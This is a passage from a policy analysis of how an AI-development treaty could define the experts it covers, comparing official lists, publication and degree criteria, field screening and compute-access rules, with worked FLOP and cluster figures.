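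Employers also have reasons to be dishonest about whom they nominate. A company that needs its best researchers to attend foreign conferences could leave them off its list, while one that feared losing an engineer to a foreign rival could nominate her to make the move harder. Officials would struggle to detect either, because few can tell whether a particular engineer was essential to a training run. They could ask her employer's competitors, but those companies have interests that could bias their answers.

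### Designation under a statute in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korean law gives the decision to a committee under the Prime Minister. Under the *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022), the government first designates strategic technologies. It must consider factors including their effect on supply chains, security, exports and jobs. The Act also requires the committee to deliberate on the designation of specialised personnel in those technologies.

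The Prime Minister chairs the committee, which has up to 20 members. The *Enforcement Decree of the Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022) gives seats to the ministers of finance, education, science and trade, among others, and to the director of the National Intelligence Service. The Prime Minister also appoints outside experts from industry, universities and research institutes. A quorum is a majority of members, and a decision needs a majority of those present, so six votes could be enough when all 20 seats are filled.

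This gives the people concerned more certainty than an unpublished list would. The government must designate a technology before it can name anyone who works on it, so an engineer in an undesignated field can be fairly sure that she will not be named. Her employer can also ask the trade ministry whether its technology qualifies, and the ministry must answer in writing within 15 days, excluding any time it needs for a technical examination. However, the government may keep a designation secret if publishing it would risk leaking the technology, which would remove much of that certainty.

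Putting ministers, intelligence officers and engineers on one committee also makes favouritism harder, since a company would have to influence several people who answer to different institutions. It does not help the committee know which experts matter. Ministers can consider the status of a technology at length, but they can hardly examine hundreds of engineers, so they will probably approve names that others have prepared.

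These laws can also apply to foreigners. *日本人が韓国企業から日本企業に転職する際の産業技術保護法／国家先端戦略産業法上の争点に関する事例の検討* (2023) is a case study of a Japanese chip engineer who leaves a Korean company for a Japanese one. JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency, commissioned it from a Korean law firm.

Taiwan relies more on government funding to decide who is covered. Under a 2022 amendment to its law on relations with mainland China, people who work on designated core technologies need approval to visit the mainland if government funding for the work reaches a set level. A researcher or her employer can check the accounts, so coverage depends much less on an official's opinion of her. A funding test would work poorly for AI because private companies pay for most frontier training. It would cover a university group with a state grant but miss a better-informed team at a company that took no public money.

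### What a list gains and loses

The strongest argument for letting officials name people is that some experts have little public record. A cluster engineer who knows how to keep a large training run going may have published nothing, hold no senior title and appear on no contributor list, yet her colleagues know how good she is. If one of them tells an official, the official can add her the same day. A list also works better when people change jobs. Officials with this power could have kept Ilya Sutskever covered after he left OpenAI and added his new colleagues as he hired them.

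Mistakes in a list of named people are harder to correct than mistakes in applying a rule. If a regulator wrongly decides that someone spent three months on pretraining, project records can prove the mistake, but little evidence can test an official's judgement that someone is strategically important. A listed engineer cannot prove that she is unimportant, and an outside auditor cannot estimate what share of the list belongs on it without first inventing a criterion. A list is also hard to plan around. The people on China's list learned of the restriction when officials told them, and someone choosing between two jobs today has no way to know which would lead to the same restriction. Any right to notice and appeal would have to make up for the missing criterion.

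Such lists also tend to grow. An official may lose his job for leaving out someone who later gives secrets to a rival, but he faces almost no penalty for adding unnecessary names. In 2025 China advised private AI staff against visiting the United States. By May 2026 it required selected individuals to get approval to travel, and by September it had extended this requirement to some of their relatives. If 1,000 listed people each have a spouse and one child, covering their families brings the total to 3,000, and precision cannot exceed one-third unless some relatives are also experts. Covering relatives presumably makes the expert more likely to come home, but it restricts people who know nothing about AI.

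A fixed maximum would counter some of this pressure. If the law allowed 500 names, an official adding a name to a full list would have to remove another, and so compare the two people. Names could also lapse after two years unless the official gave fresh reasons. Neither measure would stop officials from choosing the wrong people in the first place.

A travel list may also drive away the people it is meant to keep. Bloomberg warned in May that engineers with international ambitions might leave China earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to list. Recall could then look very high among those who stay while the country loses much of its next generation. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

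China's government wants to keep its know-how at home, so it has good reason to put its best people on its list. Under a treaty to halt AI development, a government could leave the staff of a secret project off its list, and its partners could not call this a breach because the treaty would not define who belongs there. If the treaty had a written test based on frontier training experience, partners could at least ask why an engineer credited on a large model was missing.

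A treaty could instead let each government name a limited number of the other's researchers for interview. That would remove the incentive to hide people, and a small quota would discourage frivolous choices. But each request would reveal whom the requesting government's intelligence service had noticed, so a government might hold back the names that interested it most.

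## Covering people by publications, degrees and field of study

When an official draws up a list of names, outsiders have no criterion to check it against. Publications could provide one, because anyone can count a researcher's papers and citations. A rule might cover everyone with a recent paper at a leading conference, or everyone with more than a certain number of citations. Either version would reach academics, whom rules based on employers mostly miss and whose new methods may need only a few chips.

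### A ranking built from conference papers

The best-known ranking of this kind is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank inside the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It samples researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective machine-learning conferences. In 2022 NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers, 25.6 per cent of those submitted, and MacroPolo treats their authors as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers. It also reports on an elite tier, the top 2 per cent, which probably consists of people whose papers the organisers picked for a talk. NeurIPS (2022) counted 184 such papers in the main programme, about 1.8 per cent of submissions.

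"Top 20 per cent" is less exact than it sounds. An acceptance rate describes papers, and people who submit many papers get many chances. If every paper had an independent 25 per cent chance, someone who submitted five would have a 76 per cent chance of getting at least one in. The percentage also compares people only with others who submit to the conference. The first edition, *The Global AI Talent Tracker* (2020), put the number of people who submitted to the 2019 meeting at 15,920. The ranking leaves out an engineer who never writes papers, rather than placing her in the bottom 80 per cent.

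MacroPolo built its sample to compare countries and track researchers moving between them. The sample works well enough for that, because errors about individuals matter little when they are spread evenly. A drafter who turned it into a legal definition would also have to choose a cut-off, and that choice greatly affects how many people are covered.

| Cut-off at NeurIPS 2025 | Papers | Share of submissions | Authors, roughly |
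|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 77 | 0.4 per cent | 260 |
| Talks and "spotlight" papers | 765 | 3.5 per cent | 2,600 |
| All accepted papers | 5,290 | 24.5 per cent | 18,000 |

The total comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and the breakdown comes from a post by root (2025), a user of the CSPaper forum. The last column assumes the same number of authors per paper as in 2022, when Paper Digest's *NeurIPS 2022 Highlights* (2022) listed about 9,900 authors for some 2,900 papers. The column probably understates the two smaller groups, because fewer people in them have more than one paper.

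The number of people covered can also change while the rule stays the same. NeurIPS accepted 3.7 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, at a similar acceptance rate. But the number of talks fell from 184 in 2022 to 77 in 2025, although submissions roughly doubled. Under a rule that covered people who gave talks, the conference committee's decision to schedule fewer of them would have more than halved the number of researchers the state was monitoring.

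A statute should not rely on a third party's ranking either. MacroPolo has closed and announced that it would publish no new work on its site, but a page labelled Version 3.0 of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* has appeared under its name, apparently published by someone else. The page describes 4,622 researchers from three conferences that, by its own count, accepted 9,087 papers, or about one researcher for every two papers. It also puts 72 per cent of China-educated researchers at American institutions, whereas the 2023 edition found more of them staying in China. Just Security reported the 72 per cent figure as MacroPolo's finding, and a regulator could easily make the same mistake.

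### Model builders with modest records

DeepSeek is a good test of how many important people a publication rule would miss, because the Chinese company names many of the people who work on its models. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, a free research database, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and found usable profiles for 211. Those 211 had a mean of 1,059 citations but a median of only 249, because a few people had far more than the rest. The 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 model had a mean of 4,403 and a median of 338.

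A rule that covered researchers with more than 1,000 citations would therefore have missed more than half of each team, and more than half of the 31 people who worked on all five DeepSeek papers, whose median citation count was 501. Zegart and Johnston present these figures as proof that the company's staff were less inexperienced than the press had suggested. They are right that the records are respectable for young researchers, but many academics who have never trained a large model have better ones.

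Citations also take time to accumulate. An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers 356 people on seven DeepSeek papers. Their median citation count was 681, partly because other researchers had cited the company's 2025 papers heavily. This group is not identical to the earlier one, but the increase is large. A threshold of 500 citations would have excluded most of DeepSeek's authors in early 2025, after they had trained the V3 and R1 models, but would have covered most of its authors a year later.

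Companies differ widely in how much they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI, adjusting for authors from other institutions, and credited Google DeepMind with 969, OpenAI with 64 and Anthropic with 62. Google DeepMind would look about fifteen times as important as either rival if judged by papers alone. The study also mentions a suggestion that Google DeepMind now deliberately publishes less to keep its work from competitors. In June, The Information (2026) described a general move by frontier companies to release less research.

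Start-ups publish even less. Roughly Daily, a blog, quotes an article in *Science* about a study led by John Ioannidis, who researches how science is done. His team identified 317 AI companies that had reached a valuation of a billion dollars and searched for papers with a company researcher as first or last author, the positions that usually mark a leading role. Such companies led about one in 1,000 AI papers in 2025. Many of the 317 sell applications and have little research to report, so the figure is a poor guide to how much OpenAI or Anthropic publishes. Nobody has counted the engineers at those companies who have never published a paper.

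### Authors a rule would cover by mistake

A rule that covered every author of a paper would include people who may have done no research. The DeepSeek-V3 paper credits 197 people, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation, 17 in business and compliance, and two in mixed roles. Almost a quarter would be covered wrongly, or fewer if some of the annotators did the more skilled kind of data work. A citation threshold would eventually cover these people too, because they share the credit when other researchers cite the paper.

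The company's labels could help a regulator separate the groups, but they change from paper to paper. The R1 paper marks 18 of its 194 authors as core contributors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) goes back to listing researchers and annotators separately. The names are in alphabetical order by first name, so an author's position doesn't show what they contributed. Some authors appear only as initials and a common surname, such as H. Zhang.

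If a rule covered people by their conference papers, most of those it wrongly covered would be students and people who apply machine learning to something harmless. It would treat a doctoral student with one paper on reading X-rays the same as the person who designed a frontier model's training run. Even if half of the 5,000 technical staff at the top companies had a paper at NeurIPS in 2025, which is a generous guess, a rule covering all 18,000 authors would have a recall of 50 per cent among those staff and a precision of about 14 per cent.

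Databases also confuse people who share a name. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, sampled 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe and checked how OpenAlex and Clarivate, a commercial service, had sorted their papers. Clarivate gave 147 of the Chinese scholars more than one identity. It also created identities that combined several people, with 40 in the Chinese sample, 5 in the American and 171 in the European. OpenAlex had no identity for 72 of the Chinese scholars and 108 of the Americans. Chinese names are a particular problem because different names are often spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.

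Zegart and Johnston's results, which rely on OpenAlex, probably include cases where the database merged different people's records. They link DeepSeek's authors to American institutions including Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and FuelCell Energy, which are unlikely places to find language-model engineers. They also show the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Study* reports that he earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University. OpenAlex may have merged his record with that of someone who shares his name. Such errors have a limited effect on a study of averages, but under a control rule someone would have to register, or ask permission to travel, because of a stranger's papers.

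### Papers written with AI

AI agents have made papers weaker evidence of skill, as they have training experience. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers post their papers, roughly doubled in two years and reached 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), reported that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

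The cap would not fix a rule that counts papers, because it applies to the person who submits. Six colleagues could upload twelve papers in a month and put all six names on each. A researcher who works alone can still post 24 a year.

*AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 41 million natural science papers, which found that scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. Productive scientists may have adopted the tools sooner. But if the tools explain even part of the difference, publication and citation counts now partly reflect AI use, and a threshold based on papers from 2020 would be too low for papers from 2026.

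Conference review filters out some weak work, and in a trial by Kirgis and colleagues, expert graders rejected papers that agents had produced on their own. However, reviewers accept a fairly steady share of submissions, and NeurIPS described its 2025 acceptance rate as on par with previous years. If that continues, doubling the number of submissions would double the number of covered authors, regardless of what they know. A recent paper is still decent evidence that its author can direct research on the subject, but much weaker evidence that they could keep a large training run going.

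### The incentive to stop publishing

Researchers could avoid a rule based on publications by not publishing, and a company that already wants to protect its secrets would lose little if its staff stopped. University researchers need publications to get jobs, so they would stay on the list while better-informed company engineers dropped off it. The rule would become less accurate every year as people stopped publishing to avoid it.

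Losing papers would also weaken the regime itself, because inspectors learn which methods are spreading, and who works on them, partly by reading papers. Some of the lost papers would report on how models fail or how to make them safer, and publishing that work would serve the regime's aim of reducing danger. In the United States, a duty triggered by publishing would also raise the free-speech question that courts never settled for nuclear secrets.

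A drafter can remove most of the incentive to avoid publishing by counting only papers that appeared before the government announced the rule, since nobody can unpublish those. The list would then go out of date because it would never include newcomers. It is safer to use publication records to decide whom to write to about a research ban, since a letter to 18,000 authors does little harm even though many of them are the wrong people.

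### Courses, degrees and the failed software exam

"Trained in machine learning" would be too broad a criterion, since millions of people have taken a free online course. Narrower descriptions of AI skill are still very broad. *Technical Tiers* (2025), by the European policy institute Interface, studied a sample of 1.6 million people in 31 countries whom workforce analyses would class as AI talent. It sorted them into non-technical staff, software developers and specialists in deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind current AI, because earlier analyses had grouped them together.

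Degrees are easier to verify than courses, because a university can confirm who graduated, but a rule based on them would miss some of the field's most important people. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, has no degree. Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper, has no doctorate. A rule covering people with doctorates in computer science would also include thousands of specialists in databases and computer graphics.

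Governments could set an examination of their own, and the United States has tried this with software. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998. A year later the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, opposed licensing, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the licensing exams that American states use, still introduced one for software engineering in 2013.

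Over the first five sittings, 81 people took the exam. The council reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it discontinued this one after April 2019. Few people took it because almost no software job required a licence, whereas civil engineers need one to sign off plans for a bridge. Programmers had to spend time and money on the exam for very little benefit.

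A compulsory licence would draw more candidates, but the law would then have to say which work needs one, and that definition would largely settle who is covered without the exam. Engineering exams are also designed to keep incompetent people out. A regime aimed at highly competent people would need high scorers to come forward, and anyone who did not want to be covered could skip the exam or fail on purpose.

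### Screening by field and nationality

Some governments intervene before a person has acquired the knowledge. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreigners to obtain a certificate from the Foreign Office before they start postgraduate study or research in subjects with possible military uses. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other partners are exempt. The scheme's list of subjects for research degrees includes artificial intelligence and computer science, so non-exempt doctoral students in either field need a certificate even if their projects are harmless. The shorter list for taught master's courses generally omits computing.

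Applicants describe their planned research, and officials decide each case. They refused 13 people in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures the *Guardian* published in 2023. Part of the rise came from extending the scheme to academic staff in 2021. The figures cover all subjects and do not separately count people who wanted to work on AI.

The American rule depends more on which institutions a student has been tied to. President Trump's Proclamation 10043, of May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. It exempts undergraduates and anyone in a field that the State Department judges would not help that policy. It covers AI without naming it, through a reference to "critical and emerging technologies".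 The department has not published the institutions or the exempt fields, so a machine-learning applicant may not learn that she is covered until a consular officer refuses her a visa.

The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by September 2020, and it refused just under 2,000 applications in the 2021 fiscal year. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology had estimated that the rule might block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. The pandemic kept many people from applying, so the lower count does not show that the estimate was wrong.

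Under a knowledge-security bill that the Dutch government published for consultation in April 2025, officials would screen anyone who wanted to do research or take a master's degree involving sensitive technology, regardless of nationality and including Dutch citizens. The government expected about 8,000 screenings a year. The draft left the list of technologies to a later decree, so it did not specify which kinds of AI research would count.

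University screening suits a government that wants to keep its own institutions from training a rival's experts, but many of those experts never come to these institutions. In the Hoover Institution's update, 145 of the 271 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The true share may be higher, because records that mistakenly combine different people probably add foreign affiliations more often than they remove them.

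Field labels also fit AI badly because people enter it from other fields. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei has a doctorate in physics, and his co-founder Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before he worked on language models. A list of only computing subjects would have missed both. Adding physics, mathematics and statistics would cover a large part of university science, and an applicant could still describe a project on training methods as belonging to a field the list left out.

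The Dutch design comes closest of the three to what a treaty to halt AI development would need, because it covers a country's own citizens. It would also be the most expensive to copy. At the Dutch per-capita rate, the United States would have to screen about 150,000 people a year, most of whom would have nothing to do with frontier models.

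## Covering people by access to large amounts of compute

Most of the 150,000 people such a programme would screen each year could not train a frontier model because they could not get the chips. Machine-learning skill is common, but large amounts of compute are expensive, and the companies that sell or rent them keep records. A regime could therefore cover anyone who can use enough compute, regardless of what they know.

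### Owners, budget holders, users and administrators

A large cluster has an owner, a manager who approves spending on it, engineers who submit jobs to it and administrators who keep it running. These are usually different people, often at different companies. A rule covering "anyone with access to large-scale compute" would leave a court to guess which of them it included.

Nearly all owners of large amounts of compute are companies. Scher and colleagues observe that individuals very rarely own more than 16 H100s, and developers can rent chips instead of buying them. A rule for owners would cover the companies that rent out chips but miss most of the people who train models. That rule suits duties about the chips, such as reporting their location.

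A rule covering the people who approve compute budgets would produce a very short list. At an AI company, it would include the executives and research leaders who decide which experiments get chips. The regime could reasonably require them to certify that no training run exceeds the legal limit, much as chief executives certify accounts. The rule would also cover a hospital finance director who pays for a cluster that analyses scans. It would miss the engineers whom a secret project would most want to hire, because they use compute that somebody else has approved.

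Those engineers submit the jobs, and the cluster's logs record which account started each one. But many people with accounts on a large cluster use only a few chips. Suppose a university has 1,000 chips and 2,000 account holders, ten of whom are allowed to use more than 16 chips at once. A rule that covered every account holder would apply to 2,000 people, while a rule that covered only those with quotas above 16 chips would apply to ten.

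Administrators can raise those quotas, create accounts and sometimes delete logs. They may know nothing about training a model, but anyone who wanted to hide a banned run on a legal cluster would need them to help or fail to notice. There are few administrators, so a regime could ask them to report unusual use without burdening many people.

### The draft agreement's limits

The draft agreement from MIRI limits clusters and training runs separately. Governments would have to put every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exactly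 at the limit.

A training run below 10²² FLOP needs no approval. Above that level, a government must report the run in advance and provide all the code, the data and a FLOP estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, although the agreement's technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology.

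The draft also bans more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them but might limit how much people improve them.

How long a run takes links the limit on clusters to the limits on runs. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they reach half that speed. Sixteen chips then perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and would take about two weeks to perform 10²² FLOP and about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

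An H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly halves both times. Scher and colleagues' estimate of "around one week" for 10²² FLOP on 16 chips fits 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. Their draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who switches to 8-bit reaches the legal limit sooner but can't do more operations under it.

| Size of run | 16 chips, 16-bit | 16 chips, 8-bit | 760 chips, 16-bit |
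|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins | 2 weeks | 1 week | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training of older models | 5 months | 10 weeks | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models | 4 years | 2 years | 1 month |

The last column shows the cluster size at which an American rule of November 2026 begins to apply.

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips is unlikely to spend four years on a banned run. But they could exceed the monitoring threshold in two weeks and the limit for older models in five months, without owning a cluster that inspectors had to know about.

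Larger clusters may also escape notice. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. Governments would depend on sales records, compulsory reports and interviews to find clusters of between 16 and 10,000 chips, so the claim that using large amounts of compute leaves a record is weakest in that range.

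Renting also lets more people do large training runs than the price of chips suggests. The chips rented for the Athanor campaign, in which AI agents post-trained a small model, cost roughly $3.50 an hour each. At that price, if chips run at half their peak 16-bit speed, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $20,000 and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about $2 million. Many university groups could afford the smaller run, and a rich individual could afford the larger one.

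### Falling compute needs

The draft's limits are fixed numbers, so they weaken as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for training drops threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it will drop 27-fold in three years. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take about 3.7 × 10²². Sixteen chips could train it in about eight weeks instead of four years, and the run would be legal if inspectors approved it.

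To keep the same protection for three years, inspectors would have to lower the limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to less than one. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they think monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

The limits would become obsolete much sooner at the 60-fold yearly rate that MIRI's technical governance team suggested for catch-up progress. After one year, training that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10²², which 16 chips could perform in 24 days. After two years, a single chip could do the work in under a week. A secret project that copies published models is catching up, so the faster rate may apply to it until it passes what others have published.

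Lowering the FLOP and cluster limits would also change who is covered, and the head of the agreement's technical body could do so overnight under an emergency power like the one in the book's draft. A drafter could keep people from becoming covered mid-project by applying each new limit only to runs that start after it takes effect.

### What cloud companies know about their customers

Banks must identify their customers, which makes money laundering harder. Several proposals would put the same duty, called "know your customer", on companies that rent out compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require it, so that providers could report high-risk customers and refuse some of them. The paper acknowledged that the scheme would miss some models that malicious actors develop or use. A threshold low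 enough to include every model would require collecting too much information to be useful.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that compute providers log all use under unique user identities and deny compute above a threshold to anyone they have not verified. Regulators would inspect the records. If "user" means an individual, these records would come close to a list of the people who have access to large amounts of compute.

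Cloud customers at this scale are usually companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that identification for frontier AI mainly concerns a limited number of large corporations, and favours thorough checks on those few over checks on everyone. That is sensible for finding organisations, but verifying an AI company with 2,000 employees does not show a cloud provider which of them started a run. The company issues its own logins, and the provider may see only a project name.

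A rule for individuals would therefore need a second duty, requiring the customer to record who is behind each login and show regulators the record. This would have the same problem as the American payments to Soviet scientists, which relied too heavily on the employer's certificate. The provider's logs offer a partial check, because an employer who leaves an engineer off the record still has to explain who used the chips.

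The American government proposed a customer identification rule in January 2024. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have to tell the government when foreign persons trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. A foreign person can be an individual or a company, so the rule could have identified some individuals. But it covered only foreigners, so like other nationality rules it would not suit a treaty to halt AI development.

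Even a verified identity may be false. *Governing Through the Cloud* noted in 2024 that websites already claimed to use neural networks to make convincing photographs of fake identity documents, and that criminals might forge company papers in the same way. Such forgeries probably wouldn't defeat a careful check on a few large corporations, since a provider can visit their offices, but they might defeat an automated check on thousands of small customers.

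### The American rule on remote access

For years, American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security, reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules did not apply to supplying computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy H100s could therefore rent them in a data centre abroad.

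The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and narrowed this gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. A data centre that was already serving them has 90 days to get one.

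Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it works in. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which would have cost about $24 million at the 2025 price. The threshold is 47 times the draft agreement's limit for unmonitored clusters. A Chinese company that rented slightly fewer chips would need no licence under this provision and could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

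The difference reflects each measure's purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as keeping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions. The bureau wants to limit how far Chinese companies can scale up, whereas a treaty to halt AI development would have to stop any training run, whoever conducted it.

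The rule requires checks on companies, not on the people who use the chips. Data centres and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries, so an individual matters mainly as an owner. A Chinese engineer at a British company can use as many chips as her employer gives her, while a British engineer at the London subsidiary of a Shenzhen company may have an employer that cannot rent enough, because its parent company is in China.

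The rule's wording seems to leave out an individual who rents chips for herself, because she has no headquarters. It does cover compute supplied "to or for" a listed company, so she could not rent chips on that company's behalf. The omission matters little at a threshold of 760 chips, which few people could pay for alone, but it would matter a great deal at 16.

### Split accounts and borrowed logins

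Suppose a company splits a training run across five unconnected providers, renting 200 chips from each. It has 1,000 chips, but no provider knows of more than 200. The American rule adds up the compute in "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to work as a unified whole. The five providers' data centres are not linked in that sense. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives this kind of divided training run as one reason to tie accounts firmly to particular people and entities.

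The draft agreement forbids networking small sets of chips into a large cluster, or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, but inspectors would still have to detect violations. A shared register of each verified customer's monthly use at every provider would expose a company that split its use among providers, if it gave them all the same name. Slow connections between sites also make it harder to train one model across them, which is partly why the draft restricts research on doing so.

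A drafter might try to prevent splitting by counting all the compute a person uses in a year, but the limit would have to be high. One H100 running at half speed performs 10²² FLOP in under eight months, so an annual limit at that level would cover any doctoral student who kept a single chip busy for most of the year, even if she ran only small experiments.

Borrowed logins are harder to detect because a log records the account, not the person using it. Teams often share accounts for automated jobs, and an engineer who wants to avoid coverage can ask a colleague to start the run. Physical security keys make casual lending harder but do not stop a colleague who agrees to help. A better remedy is to hold account holders responsible for whatever runs under their names, which makes lending a login risky.

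AI agents make the log even less informative. If the four eight-chip servers in the Athanor campaign were in one building and had chips as powerful as H100s, they would have formed a cluster of 32 chips, twice the draft agreement's limit. The program that submitted the jobs cannot register or be interviewed. The rule should therefore count an agent's compute toward the person who gave the agent its budget, and add up the compute of all the agents working for that person. Otherwise someone could use 400 chips by running 50 agents with eight chips each, and still stay below a limit of 16.

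An agent with a payment card could also rent more chips by itself. Providers could refuse any account that did not name a responsible person, although that person might not know what the agent was doing.

### Inventors and scientists outside AI

A rule based on compute would miss many of the people who invent better training methods. About half the innovations in the study that Scher cites took less than eight H100s, which is half the draft agreement's limit for unmonitored clusters. Eight H100s cost about $28 an hour at the Athanor price, or less than $700 a day, so a threshold low enough to cover these inventors would also cover anyone who spends a few hundred dollars to test an idea.

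Many people use very large clusters for work that has nothing to do with frontier AI. The draft agreement lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of clusters that governments must monitor, and climate scientists, astronomers and chemists use supercomputers. Covering everyone with a supercomputer account would repeat, on a smaller scale, the mistake of covering everyone who has taken a machine-learning course.

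A drafter can exclude most people who use large amounts of compute for purposes other than AI development by counting only training runs. The draft agreement defines a training run as computation that adjusts an AI's weights and other parameters. A climate simulation that solves physical equations is not a training run. An astronomer who trains a model to sort galaxies is doing a training run, but she will rarely need 10²² FLOP. The definition also excludes engineers who run finished models for millions of customers, even though they may control more chips than anyone else in the company.

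The American rule makes a similar exclusion for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts, because the bureau does not consider them the same threat to national security. These exclusions depend on inspectors being able to tell one kind of work from another. A dishonest user can label a training run as a simulation, and billing records would not reveal the false label. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and they hope that later chips will have tamper-resistant features that report what kind of work the chips are doing.

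The draft already requires reports for runs above 10²² FLOP, and these would be an easy source of names. The reports must include code, data and a FLOP estimate but need not list people, and the register of clusters records chips, locations and connections. Governments could add the person who approved each run, the engineers allowed to submit jobs to it and the administrators of the cluster. These people do legal work close to the banned kind, so they need to know exactly where the limits are. Inspectors would also know whom to ask if a run changed. Anyone training a model in secret would file no report, and would have to be found through the chips, witnesses or a record of past work.

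## Combining the criteria, with one example worked in numbers

Compute records show who could start a large training run today, and personnel records show who has helped with one before. One rule can use both, and can also draw on staff lists, publication databases or officials' judgement. Combining criteria helps most when they fail for different reasons.

| Criterion | Whom it misses | Whom it wrongly covers | Proof it needs | How people avoid it |
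|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training experience | Inventors who use few chips, newcomers who rely on AI agents | People with minor roles or outdated skills | Personnel files, project records, sworn declarations | Hard to undo, but easy to deny with the employer's help |
| Employer and job | Founders who have just left, academics, some contractors | Recruiters, accountants, sales staff | Payrolls and computer permissions | Resign, or move the team to an unlisted company |
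| Official designation | Anyone officials have not noticed or prefer to hide | People listed to be on the safe side, sometimes their relatives | An official's decision, often based on employers' nominations | Hard for the person, easy for an employer or government that supplies the names |
| Publications, degrees and field | Company engineers who publish nothing | Students, applied researchers, people with the same name | Public databases and university records | Stop publishing |
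| Access to compute | Inventors who use few chips, experts between jobs | Scientists outside AI, holders of idle accounts | Cloud accounts and cluster logs | Borrow a login or split a run |

Employers supply most of the proof for both frontier experience and employment, so one false employer record can defeat both criteria. If a rule combines experience with compute instead, the cloud provider's logs provide a second source of evidence.

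### "Or" and "and"

A rule that joins two criteria with "or" covers anyone who meets either of them. It misses only the dangerous people who meet neither, but it covers the harmless people that each criterion picks up by mistake. A rule that joins them with "and" covers only people who meet both, which removes many harmless people but also any dangerous person who fails one of them. "Or" therefore raises recall and usually lowers precision, while "and" usually does the reverse.

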